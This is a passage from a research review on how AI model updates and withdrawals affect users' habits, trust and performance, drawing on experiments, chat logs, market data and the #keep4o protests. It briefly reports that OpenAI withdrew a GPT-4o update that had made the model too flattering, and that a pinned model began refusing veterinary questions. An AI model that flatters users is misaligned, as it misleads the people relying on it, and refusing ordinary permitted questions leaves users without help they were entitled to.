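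Researchers have the same difficulty, and Kaplan's remedy is to compare a model with itself first. If a model gets each question right 97% of the time, two runs of the same version will have a compatibility score of about 0.97, not 1. A score of 0.875 between versions would then include about three points of loss unrelated to the update. Sheng and Lu made their models always choose the most likely next word, which makes results repeatable but records only one of the answers a user might get. When two answers are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the model can also produce a flip.

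For one task, Chen and colleagues compared the change between versions with the variation between runs of the same version. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its survey opinions between March and June, whereas two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. Most of the change therefore came from the update rather than random variation. They had set the randomness low, so the same model would probably have varied more in everyday chat.

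On some matters of judgement, switching models may change the answers only somewhat more than waiting a month. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), several chatbots rated the same items every day. After 25 days, the ratings that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus gave to presidential actions differed from their own earlier ratings by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. Ratings from different models on the same day differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points. Part of the drift came from shuffling the order of the items each day, which should have made no difference.

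Dated snapshots should be the most stable versions, and there is still little evidence that they change. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used an August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o to judge answers written by another model. A program gave more weight to prompting strategies whose answers won, and Liu measured how much training on one kind of task changed the weights for another. In May 2026, the effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs, well above the 0.5 threshold for a strong effect. In June, with the same settings, it was exactly zero in all eight runs. Liu concluded that OpenAI must have updated the snapshot without announcing it.

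Liu had no confirmation from OpenAI, and there are good reasons to doubt the conclusion. The requests went through a third-party service, which could have changed something itself. When Liu repeated the test through a different service on 27 June, the strong effect returned, at 1.25 over five runs. If the judge's replies had failed to register, one would also expect an effect of exactly zero in every run, and Liu excluded another GPT-4o result full of zeros as a data error. A technical fault seems at least as likely as an update that was reversed within weeks.

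*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives a more believable account of change under a fixed version. Between June and August, a model with a pinned version began refusing two questions about veterinary care. One component of its bias halved while another didn't change, so a single overall score could have hidden the shift. The model also reasoned before answering in 59% of the June runs and in all of the later ones. The researchers suspect the cause is the software that runs the model, which developers can't pin. A model's refusals and the effort behind each answer may therefore change even when its version is pinned.

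## Controlled experiments with updated or improved AI

A count of lost answers measures how much a model has changed, but not how much worse its users do as a result. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who also calculated compatibility scores for retrained classifiers. People learned when to trust an AI assistant, and then its errors changed. The participants had much the same problem as the office worker, who checks for errors where she has learned to expect them.

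### An assistant that changes halfway through a game

Online workers labelled 150 box-like objects as defective or not defective. For each object, an assistant called Marvin recommended a label. The worker could accept it or choose "compute", which represented doing the task oneself and always gave the right label. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing.

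The researchers had assigned the correct labels at random, so players could not get better at judging the objects themselves. They could only learn to recognize when Marvin was wrong, which depended on features they could see. For example, Marvin might get every blue square wrong. The game showed the reward after each decision, so a player who accepted a wrong label found out at once.

Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. A player who accepted every answer would break even, because 80 right answers in 100 earned $3.20 and 20 wrong ones cost $3.20. To make money, a player had to learn the error boundary.

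After 75 decisions, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% in one of three ways, depending on the participant's group. For one group, the error boundary stayed the same, and Marvin made fewer errors on the same kind of object. For another, the boundary changed compatibly, meaning that every answer that had been right stayed right. The errors might shrink from all blue squares to small blue squares, for instance. For the last group, the boundary changed incompatibly, and Marvin began making errors on some objects it used to get right.

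Players whose Marvin received an incompatible update did worse than players whose Marvin never changed, even though the unchanged Marvin was less accurate. Compatible updates improved performance. As the interface experiments would suggest, scores rose while players learned the original boundary, levelled off, fell after an incompatible update, and then levelled off again.

Bansal and colleagues are probably right to attribute the fall to relearning. But the incompatible update also increased the number of features in the boundary from two to three, and they found that people learn boundaries with fewer features more easily. Some of the loss might therefore have affected anyone using the new Marvin, even people who had never used the old one. The players with compatible updates also got a three-feature boundary and improved, but they could ignore the extra feature without losing anything.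 A group that started the game with the new Marvin would have separated the effect of old habits from the difficulty of the new boundary.

### How much an outdated boundary can cost

Under these payoffs, a more accurate assistant can leave people worse off. Suppose a player has learned the old boundary perfectly, and all of the new Marvin's errors fall on objects where she used to trust it. She still accepts 80 recommendations in 100, of which 65 are now right and 15 wrong. The 65 earn $2.60 and the 15 cost $2.40, so she makes 20 cents on 100 objects.

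| Assistant and player | Average earnings per object |
|---|---|
| Old Marvin, player knows the boundary | 3.2 cents |
| New Marvin, player still uses the old boundary | 0.2 cents |
| New Marvin, player accepts everything | 1.0 cent |
| New Marvin, player knows the new boundary | 3.4 cents |

These figures illustrate the design; Bansal and colleagues did not measure them. In this worst case, the player would do better if she forgot what she had learned and accepted every recommendation. This is negative transfer in the strict sense, because she performs worse with her experience than she would without it.

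The payoffs also made it almost certain that an incompatible update would hurt, so the direction of the result is less informative than it looks. A player who knew the new boundary from the moment of the update would earn $2.55 on the remaining 75 objects, compared with $2.40 if Marvin had stayed the same. She could therefore gain at most 15 cents from the update, while accepting one wrong answer cost her 16. If she accepted ten wrong answers before she worked out the new boundary, she would need about 800 more objects to make up the loss.

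Bansal and colleagues chose a large penalty to imitate high-stakes decisions. If a wrong answer had cost only 4 cents, the player with the outdated boundary would have earned 2.0 cents per object, well below 3.2 but far above zero. The same update can therefore seriously disrupt someone extracting contract terms while causing only minor problems for someone drafting birthday messages.

### Old prompts on a better model

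Experiments with generative AI, which produces text or pictures from a written prompt, have had more encouraging results. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) analysed data from December 2023 on 1,893 people who tried to reproduce a target picture with an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote prompts automatically, and didn't tell them which they had.

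Each participant had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. The target stayed on the screen beside the generated pictures so people could compare them. To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten pictures from it and used software to measure their average similarity to the target. They paid each participant $4, plus an $8 bonus for those in the top 20%.

People using DALL-E 3 without rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, a modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and this difference grew over the ten attempts. The better scores could therefore have come from the model, the prompts, or both.

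To separate the effect of the new model from that of people's changed wording, Jahani and colleagues later reran the prompts. Several weeks after the original experiment, they ran both the prompts written for DALL-E 2 and those written for DALL-E 3 on both models. The model's contribution is the difference in results between DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 on the prompts written for DALL-E 2. The contribution of the changed wording is the difference in results between the two sets of prompts when both are run on DALL-E 3.

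| Similarity to the target, compared with old prompts on the old model | On DALL-E 2 | On DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

The change of model alone produced 51% of the gain from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3, and changes in users' prompts produced the other 49%. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 did better on DALL-E 3 than on DALL-E 2, which is positive transfer.

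The even split depends on which change one counts first. Running the new prompts on the old model adds only 0.0020, and switching to the new model then adds 0.0144, or 88% of the total. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the longer prompts were useful mainly to a model that could follow them. The estimate for the prompts is also rough. Its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% range of about 0.001 to 0.015, so the new prompts could account for a small part of the gain or for most of it.

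Nor will people always put more work into prompts when a model improves. Jahani and colleagues represent the quality of the result as

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the model's capability, s the user's skill and x the effort put into the prompt. Each unit of effort costs k, and the user chooses x to make Q − kx as large as possible. The best choice is x = ln(θs/k)/(θs). They write that effort rises with capability, but by this formula it does so only while θs/k is below about 2.7, which means that effort is fairly expensive. Suppose s is 1 and an update raises θ from 0.5 to 0.8. If k is 0.3, effort rises from 1.02 to 1.23. If k is 0.1, it falls from 3.2 to 2.6, and quality reaches 0.875 instead of the 0.92 that the old effort would have given. The user has accepted a slightly worse picture to save work.

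The participants had a reason to keep trying because a bonus worth twice their basic pay depended on their best picture. People in ordinary jobs might respond to a better model by writing less.

No participant in this experiment experienced an update. Each person used one model, and the researchers replayed prompts written for one model on another. The replays show what people would get if they kept their prompts the same, but not how someone with months of DALL-E 2 habits would behave. Such a person might adapt within ten attempts, as the newcomers did, or might never think to try a longer prompt.

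Tripathi and colleagues found, using database prompts, that old prompts don't always do better on a new model. A picture can be slightly closer to its target, but a database query with the wrong column name fails completely.

### Harm and missed gains

These experiments suggest that keeping an old habit can disadvantage a user in different ways. She may be harmed, performing worse than she did before the update, or she may miss a gain she could achieve by changing her habits.

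| | Before the update | After it, with old habits | After it, with suitable habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration from Bansal and colleagues' game | 3.2 cents | 0.2 cents | 3.4 cents |
| Jahani and colleagues' similarity scores | 0 | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

Nearly all of the player's shortfall in Bansal and colleagues' game is harm, because even with perfect knowledge of the new boundary she could do only slightly better than before. In Jahani and colleagues' experiment, the shortfall is entirely a missed gain, because a person reusing old prompts would still get better pictures than before and have no reason to complain.

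Theories of negative transfer predict harm, but they explain little about missed gains, which involve no drop in performance and so no recovery. The closest parallel in interface research is expert shortcuts, which few people adopt even though they would save time. In both cases, users stay with a method that still works.

One update can cause both unnecessary checking and missed errors. The office worker may keep checking notice periods that are now reliable while missing new errors in the renewal dates. A wrong date will probably cause trouble eventually, but she won't find out that the notice periods no longer need checking unless she records how often her checks find a mistake.

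Similarly, a player in the game who kept computing every blue square after a compatible update would earn as much as before but miss the extra money from the large blue squares that Marvin now got right. But compatible updates did improve performance, so some players must have benefited from Marvin's new abilities.

### Why a live test can mislead

Providers often compare models through A/B testing, which gives different models to randomly chosen groups of users and measures what people achieve with their actual habits. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows why the results are hard to interpret, even though the method seems ideal for detecting disruption. People choose what to ask partly based on earlier answers, so two groups with different models soon start asking for different things.

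Li gives an invented example in which 100 users of each model ask for help with a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but the new one's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages people to try something harder. In the second round, the old model gets 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, while the new model gets 10 routine and 80 difficult. The new model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old one on 30%, while both still succeed on 90% of routine ones. Yet the new model's overall success rate in that round is 72.2%, compared with 83.3% for the old one.

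If the old model's second-round requests were replayed on the new model, its success rate would be 87.8%, which is 4.4 points higher than the old model's. In the live test, users' harder requests lower the new model's score by 15.6 points, leaving it 11.1 points behind the old model. Users were attempting more with the new model, but a provider that looked only at the success rate might think the update had disrupted them.

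The opposite mistake is also possible. When people have learned that the old model can't do a task, they sensibly stop asking for it, so a live test of a new model that can do it may show no improvement at first.

Analysts sometimes drop the first interactions from a live test so that the novelty of a new version doesn't distort the result. Li points out that this gives more weight to later requests, when the two groups' tasks may differ more. Dropping the first interactions would also remove much of the performance dip, which is worst just after the change.

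### Silent changes

Players in Bansal and colleagues' game could see their score fall, but chatbot users usually have to infer a change from the answers alone. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people can do this with two face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021. They asked 252 people to identify subjects of American Civil War portraits by searching a database for other photographs of the same person. Each participant did eight searches, and the software picked one of the models at random each time without showing which.

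After every search but the first, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous search. They were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change slightly less often when the model had changed (57% of cases) than when it hadn't (62%).

This is surprising because the old model returned an average of 378 results per search and the new one 20, and the screen showed both counts when people made the comparison. The number of results had no significant effect on their answers, and they relied instead on how accurate each search had seemed. Since nearly every search used a different portrait, accuracy would have seemed to vary even with a single model.

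People rated the new model as more accurate, at 34 on a scale from −100 to 100 versus 18 for the old one, and spent about 17 seconds less on each search. It seems that people can respond to a better model without being able to tell that it is a different one.

Mohanty and colleagues describe the improvement in people's own performance as minimal. People found 62.6% of the correct matches with the new model and 56.1% with the old one, and about 81% of the matches they reported were correct with either model. However, these percentages count only matches that the software included in its results. In the researchers' benchmark, the new model retrieved 76% of all correct matches and the old one 54%. Multiplying the two rates for each model suggests that people found roughly 48% of all correct matches with the new model (0.76 × 0.626) and 30% with the old one (0.54 × 0.561). People apparently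 got much of the new model's benefit without knowing they were using it.

The model could change after every search, so participants had little chance to form habits. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether people notice an update than of whether it disrupts them.

Mohanty and colleagues' second study involved people with established habits. Ten regular users of a photo-identification website, which had long used the older model, kept diaries for two weeks after the newer one became available. They knew about the new model and could switch between the two with a button. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. One user enjoyed searching the old model's long lists, where a match might be far down, but others found hundreds of results overwhelming.

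Telling people that a model has changed doesn't show them which habits to revise. These users disagreed about what had changed even though the models were labelled. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another thought the old one used a wider range of features. One said the old model was slower, although both took the same time to retrieve results.

### Announced changes and changed explanations

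In *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), participants judged 30 cases with help from an AI model, which recommended an answer and highlighted the two facts that had influenced it most. After 15 cases, the researchers told everyone they were updating the model and made them wait for the update to finish. The new model gave every group the same recommendations, and only the facts it highlighted differed between groups. Some people saw the same two facts the old model would have highlighted, while others saw one or two different ones.

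In one experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most of them knew little about. In two others, 394 and 412 people judged whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. In the loan experiments, the researchers could make the explanations more sensible after the update by replacing facts such as the borrower's home state with income or credit score, or less sensible by doing the reverse.

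The changed explanations had no reliable effect on how often people followed the recommendations in any of the experiments. In the loan experiments, however, satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations when the explanations became much more sensible and fell by 0.39 when they became much less sensible, compared with people whose explanations had stayed the same. Reported trust moved in the same directions, though less clearly. A provider that measured satisfaction would have seen a success in one case and a failure in the other, although people relied on the model about equally in both.

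The reactions came mainly from people who had understood the old model. Before the update, Wang and Yin asked participants three questions about how it made its predictions, and fewer than 30% in each experiment answered all three correctly. Among those who did, more sensible explanations raised satisfaction by 0.69 standard deviations. This fits the prediction that people who have learned a system best react most when it changes, although those who answered correctly may also have paid closer attention throughout.

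Among people who had understood the old model, those who noticed a larger change in the explanations tended to think the model had become more accurate, although accuracy didn't depend on the explanations. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect an update to improve the model and treat the size of the visible change as a sign of how much it improved.

Expectations affect ratings of language models too. In a controlled study of 162 people, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated the same model's usefulness and intelligence markedly differently depending on whether it was described as the latest flagship or as an older, weaker model. An announcement can therefore change users' opinions even when their work stays the same. The effect may depend on the announcement, since notices of imaginary improvements in Fleischmann and colleagues'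 word processor, if anything, lowered satisfaction.

### Checking, feedback and the missing experiment

The experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they gave people different ways of finding out whether an answer was right.

| Experiment | What changed | How people could judge an answer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | The assistant's error boundary, halfway through | Reward after every decision, or "compute" | Performance fell after incompatible updates, then levelled off |
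| Jahani and colleagues | Nothing for any one person; separate groups had different models | Comparing each picture with the target | Old prompts worked better on the new model, but less well than new prompts |
| Wang and Yin | The explanations, after an announcement | Their own judgement, with no feedback on accuracy | Satisfaction changed but reliance did not |
| Mohanty and colleagues | The model, without notice, between searches | Comparing faces by eye | People could not tell when the model had changed |

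Feedback probably explains why people recovered in Bansal and colleagues' game. In the worst case above, the AI would be newly wrong on 15 objects in 100, so a player would accept her first bad recommendation after about seven objects on average and immediately lose 16 cents. The office worker would reach the same point after about 250 contracts. The game is therefore good evidence that a shifted error boundary can hurt people, but people would recover much more slowly than they did in the game if their work kept mistakes hidden.

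Wang and Yin's participants got no feedback, and they didn't rely on the model any more or less when its explanations changed. If office workers behave the same way, a changed explanation won't be enough to make them check the answers that need checking. However, the new explanations gave no information about accuracy, so ignoring them was reasonable.

People can easily check a picture because they can see the whole result, but checking a long summary is harder because they would have to return to the original document to find what the model left out. The image experiment therefore provides more evidence about missed gains than about undetected errors.

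None of these experiments changed a language model that participants had already learned to use. Zhu and colleagues' chat logs include users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but those users chose to switch. An experiment could test the cause of disruption by letting people practise with one language model, then randomly assigning them to keep it or move to another. Comparing the two groups would show the effect of the update. A third group, new to the second model, would show whether old habits were to blame, because the people who moved would have more practice at the task and should otherwise do better than the newcomers.

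Such an experiment might need thousands of people. Jahani and colleagues had roughly 630 people in each group, assuming the groups were about equal, and could only just detect the benefit of changed prompts. If the effect of old habits on the same image task were half as large as that benefit, researchers would need nearly 4,000 people in each group, about six times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

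## What chat logs show when users change models

Outside the laboratory, some people have changed language models after months of practice, and some of their conversations are public. WildChat contains chats from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they wrote. Zhu and colleagues studied 139,535 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024. Most of their analysis covers the 2,032 people who had started at least ten sessions over at least 15 days. Of all 7,955 users, 246 started using a second model partway through.

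### Measuring phrasing

The researchers used only the first message of each session, which the user writes before seeing any reply. They separated the request from the reusable phrasing around it, so "please write a Python program" became the phrasing "please" and a request for a program. Software then turned each piece of phrasing into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two phrasings a and b is

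d = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. Identical phrasings have a distance of 0. With vectors of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3), the distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. In the real data, the average distance between two different people's phrasings was about 0.156, while one person's neighbouring sessions were 0.08 to 0.11 apart.

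To count habits, Zhu and colleagues treated a phrasing as new if it was at least 0.125 away from everything the person had written before. Two formulas fit the averages closely, where i is the number of sessions so far:

types of phrasing ≈ 1.004 ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

types of request ≈ 0.645i + 0.898

Between the fifth session and the twentieth, the average user goes from about 4 types of request to 14, but only from 2.2 types of phrasing to 3.5. Users' phrasing converges mostly in the first three to five sessions. Shuffling the order of each person's sessions almost eliminated this convergence, so it isn't just a result of having more sessions to compare.

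Users settled on different phrasings, with no sign of a shared expert style. They seem to have stopped looking once a phrasing worked, so they may not have found the best one.

### Learned habits and personal style

People also kept using the words they started with. Those who wrote "please" in one of their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else, a ratio of 11.5. Across 13 words and phrases, the ratio ranged from 5.7 for "I" to 49.4 for "hi". It was 2.2 for the letter b, which the researchers included as a meaningless comparison.

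Zhu and colleagues call this priming, meaning that early use makes later use more likely. But a polite person would write "please" early and late without any priming. The researchers tried to rule this out by giving each user a personal baseline in their statistical model, and they still found large effects. However, whether someone wrote "please" early on is also a fixed fact about that person, so this adjustment can't show whether the first sessions formed the habit or only revealed it. The difference matters for updates because someone who was already polite before using a chatbot didn't learn that habit from it, so a new model couldn't make that learning obsolete.

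Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, add to the doubt with a larger set of logs, from 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. People who became heavy users already behaved differently in their first conversations, and individuals changed little after that. Their messages became 6% to 10% more complex and their rate of completed tasks rose by at most 2%, while the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. These averages could hide people who changed in opposite directions. Still, both studies suggest that people keep their ways of using a chatbot, whether or not they learned them from it.

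### The users who moved to GPT-4

WildChat offered GPT-3.5 throughout and added GPT-4 in October 2023, on an identical page with a separate entry point. The 246 switchers had each started more than three sessions with each model. For each person, Zhu and colleagues measured the average distance between the phrasings in up to five of the last GPT-3.5 sessions, then the distance between those sessions and the first few with GPT-4. Distances among the GPT-3.5 sessions clustered near zero, while those between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sessions mostly fell between 0.1 and 0.2, a difference that chance would very rarely produce (p = 2.1 × 10⁻⁶). The researchers concluded that a new model may lead people to explore again, as they did when they were beginners.

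The comparison shows that phrasing changed, but not whether users explored different phrasings with the new model. Suppose a user wrote "please" in every GPT-3.5 session and "be brief" in every GPT-4 session. The distance between old and new sessions would be large, even though the user tried only one phrasing with GPT-4. Distinguishing exploration from a single switch also requires the distances among the GPT-4 sessions, as these invented figures illustrate.

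| What the user does | Among last GPT-3.5 sessions | Between old and new sessions | Among first GPT-4 sessions | Among later GPT-4 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explores again, then settles | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Goes straight to a new settled style | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Keeps the old style | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Zhu and colleagues compared only the distances in the first two columns. Their result is evidence against the last row, at least for the average user who switched models, but it fits the other two rows equally well.

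Some increase would probably appear even if users hadn't switched models. Two sessions from the same run of five are two places apart on average, while sessions from consecutive runs are five places apart on average and perhaps separated by weeks. Any slow drift in phrasing would therefore make sessions from different runs differ more. Drift alone is unlikely to explain the whole jump, since settled users vary so little, but the same measurement on people who stayed with GPT-3.5 would show how much it explains.

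Some of the 246 may be more than one person. WildChat identifies people by a scrambled version of their internet address, which several people can share. If one person at an address used GPT-3.5 and another used GPT-4, their phrasings would differ by about 0.156, which is in the middle of the range that Zhu and colleagues found. For this reason, Hicke and Tomlinson, who could identify Copilot users by logins and cookies, are cautious about results for individuals in WildChat. They also found that WildChat's users resemble Copilot's heaviest users more than its typical ones.

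Everyone in the group chose to try GPT-4, and people who like trying new models may also like trying new wording. They may also have given it harder tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that phrasing depends on the task: when people sought emotional support, their phrasing differed from their usual style by nearly twice as much as it did in randomly chosen groups of sessions. Comparing the same kind of task before and after the switch would remove part of this problem. It is still plausible that people were responding to the new model, because people whom Jahani and colleagues randomly assigned to a better image generator also wrote differently.

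Even a clear return to exploration would not show that the switch disrupted anyone. WildChat doesn't record whether an answer was useful, how long the work took or whether the user was annoyed, so a user might have changed their wording because the old wording had failed or because they were enjoying a better model. Judging success afterwards is hard. Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether the user's task had been completed in a sample of conversations, and the two agreed on only 62%. Users' checking habits leave even less trace in the logs. If the office worker copies a wrong renewal date into her spreadsheet, the log looks the same as if the date were right.

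If the switchers explored and then settled as beginners do, relearning the wording would take three to five sessions. That is less than a week for someone who starts a session every day, but up to five weeks for someone who starts one a week, which is longer than the gaps between ChatGPT's updates in early 2026. If they went straight to a new style, they had almost nothing to relearn. In both cases, users would give up old wording more easily than typists give up the position of a key. But these people knew they were using a different model, and users wouldn't have that reason to change what they write after a silent update.

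### Staying with one version

Usage records can show whether people keep using an old version when they are free to do so. OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets software developers use hundreds of models through one account and choose a version by name. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Midha and colleagues, 2026) grouped OpenRouter's customers by the month they first used a model, then counted how many were still using it in later months. Most left quickly, but a few early groups stayed longer, including people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. About 40% of each group was still active in the fifth month. For the Claude 4 Sonnet group, that was around October, when the model's successor, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was already gaining users.

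Aubakirova and colleagues explain this by comparing a model to Cinderella's slipper. In their account, a customer builds a system around the first model that solves their problem, and later models then have little to offer. Aubakirova and colleagues don't test this against simpler explanations. With many models and many starting months, some groups of users will stay longer than others by chance. People who adopt a model in its first month also differ from those who come later, and a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* itself describes later users as more casual.

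The study also has commercial ties. Aubakirova works for a16z, a venture capital firm, and the study recommends that investors treat loyal groups of early users as a sign of lasting advantage. OpenRouter, whose staff supplied the data, charges customers a 5.5% fee on the credits they buy. These ties don't make the 40% figure wrong, but they are a reason to look for other evidence.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used public OpenRouter data and records from Microsoft's Azure service, and found much less user loyalty. (Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and one is affiliated with Amazon, so they also have a stake in the subject.) The ten most used models of December 2025 had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none existed ten months earlier. New versions of Claude Sonnet took their use mainly from older versions. In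 an earlier analysis, Fradkin (2025) found that use of a new model rises fast and levels off within weeks.

These results can both be true, because one is based on the number of customers and the other on the amount of text. A developer who still sends an old model one request a month counts as a retained customer. If 100 customers use a model equally, and 60 leave while the other 40 halve their use, the model keeps 40% of its customers but only 20% of its use.

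Rapid upgrading suggests that, at least for those who upgrade, the expected gains from a successor outweigh the effort of relearning. Staying is harder to interpret. Customers may stay out of habit, because they still find the old model best for the job, or because they wrote its name into a program and forgot about it. *State of AI* can't distinguish between these reasons. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists other obstacles to switching, including prompt libraries and test suites tuned to one model's behaviour. Those tuned prompts are a kind of learning, but they belong to the organisation, and rewriting them is engineering work.

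Several groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then grew again, which Aubakirova and colleagues take to mean that people tried other models and came back. If so, these users would be good subjects for a study of retroactive transfer, which is how using a later system affects a person's return to an earlier one. However, people who skipped a month without trying another model would look the same in these figures.

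Businesses upgrade models far more often than they change providers. According to survey figures in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), 66% of business teams upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used within a year, while 11% changed provider. The theory of common elements would predict this difference if a new version shares more with the old model than a competitor's model does, but existing contracts and passwords would also explain it.

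### The withdrawal of June 2026

A forced withdrawal removes the problem of self-selection, because even satisfied users have to switch models. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a US government directive (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) quotes. The change was easy to notice. Willison, who was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute, got a normal reply at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time and an error at 6:59 telling him to use an older model, Opus 4.8.

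It was a poor test of lost habits, though, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days. A busy programmer could have settled on some wording by then, but many users were probably going back to a model they had used the week before and should have had little to relearn.

The best usage figures come from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a commentator's study of weekly traffic on OpenRouter. It counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) that customers sent.

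| June 2026 | 2–8 | 9–15 | 16–22 | 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| MiniMax's share | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Z.ai's share | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Total (trillion tokens) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

The commentator concludes that Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points from its peak, mainly to GLM-5.2, a cheaper model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. But MiniMax lost 4.3 points over the same fortnight without a model withdrawal, so a fall of this size is not unusual. Anthropic's traffic in the last week was only 5% lower than in Fable 5's launch week, and over a fifth higher than in the week before the launch. Most of its customers could well have moved to its other models, the alternative given in the error message. The zeros recorded for Z.ai are also doubtful, since the same analysis lists an older Z.ai model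 at about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the total.

Customers' behaviour after 1 July would be better evidence about relearning. Those who had moved to GLM-5.2 and stayed there might have been deterred by the effort of switching back, or might have found the new model good enough at a tenth of the price. If they returned within days, either switching took little effort or Fable 5 was worth the trouble. The weekly figures stop on 29 June and don't track individual customers.

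Fable 5 also returned with changes. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, the model now passed coding and debugging tasks to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic capped weekly use at 50% and planned to charge by credits from 7 July. Customers who stayed away might have objected to any of these changes. A press article, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June and then recovered. The recovery could equally reflect returning customers or new ones. By August, businesses were spending more on Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model launched in late July, than on Fable 5.

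## What users reported when their model was withdrawn

Fable 5's users had three days to get used to the model before it was withdrawn. Some users of GPT-4o had 15 months, and thousands of them protested publicly when OpenAI withdrew it. Their posts are good evidence of what they thought they had lost, but don't reliably show how well they worked afterwards.

### How GPT-4o left ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and changed it several times while people were using it. In April 2025, it withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. On 7 August 2025, it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting within hours. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company received many requests from paying customers, reversed its decision within 24 hours, and restored the model for subscribers.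 From September, however, OpenAI's software could route sensitive conversations to another model, so subscribers who selected GPT-4o did not always get its answers.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. Business and education customers could still use it inside custom GPTs until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had improved the personality of newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

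The 0.1% figure makes the group look smaller than it was. OpenAI had brought the model back for subscribers, so most free users presumably couldn't choose it. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. For every 100 million daily users, 0.1% is also 100,000 people.

### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language X posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, such as having built the model into the user's work, and about 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion. Nearly 60% fitted none of the study's ten categories.

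The share of posts about work is probably well below 13%. Lai's codebook includes feeling understood or validated under instrumental dependency, and 143 posts received the code for that feeling. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, received the code for productivity.

Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement in February. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7% cited trust or a continuing relationship, and 11.4% cited personalised support and shared history. The second category comes closest to a learned skill, because it includes help with work and ways of collaborating that people had developed over time. But 63% of the posts in it also cited trust or the relationship, which leaves 970 posts, or about 4% of those that gave a reason.

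*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025), a smaller study covering the first 48 hours, compared 74 Japanese posts with 76 English ones, nearly all from X. Emotional attachment was the main subject of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Only eight of the 150 posts were mainly about habits or effects on daily life, and six compared the models' performance. Naito attributes the difference between languages to a stronger emphasis on relationships in Japanese culture, but the study measured only which language people wrote in. It also put each post in a single category and chose the more emotional category when a post was ambiguous, which would have inflated the figures for attachment.

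All these percentages describe protesters rather than users in general. Someone who preferred GPT-5, or who fixed her prompts in an afternoon, had no reason to post #keep4o. Just ten accounts wrote 28% of Lai's posts, and Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts.

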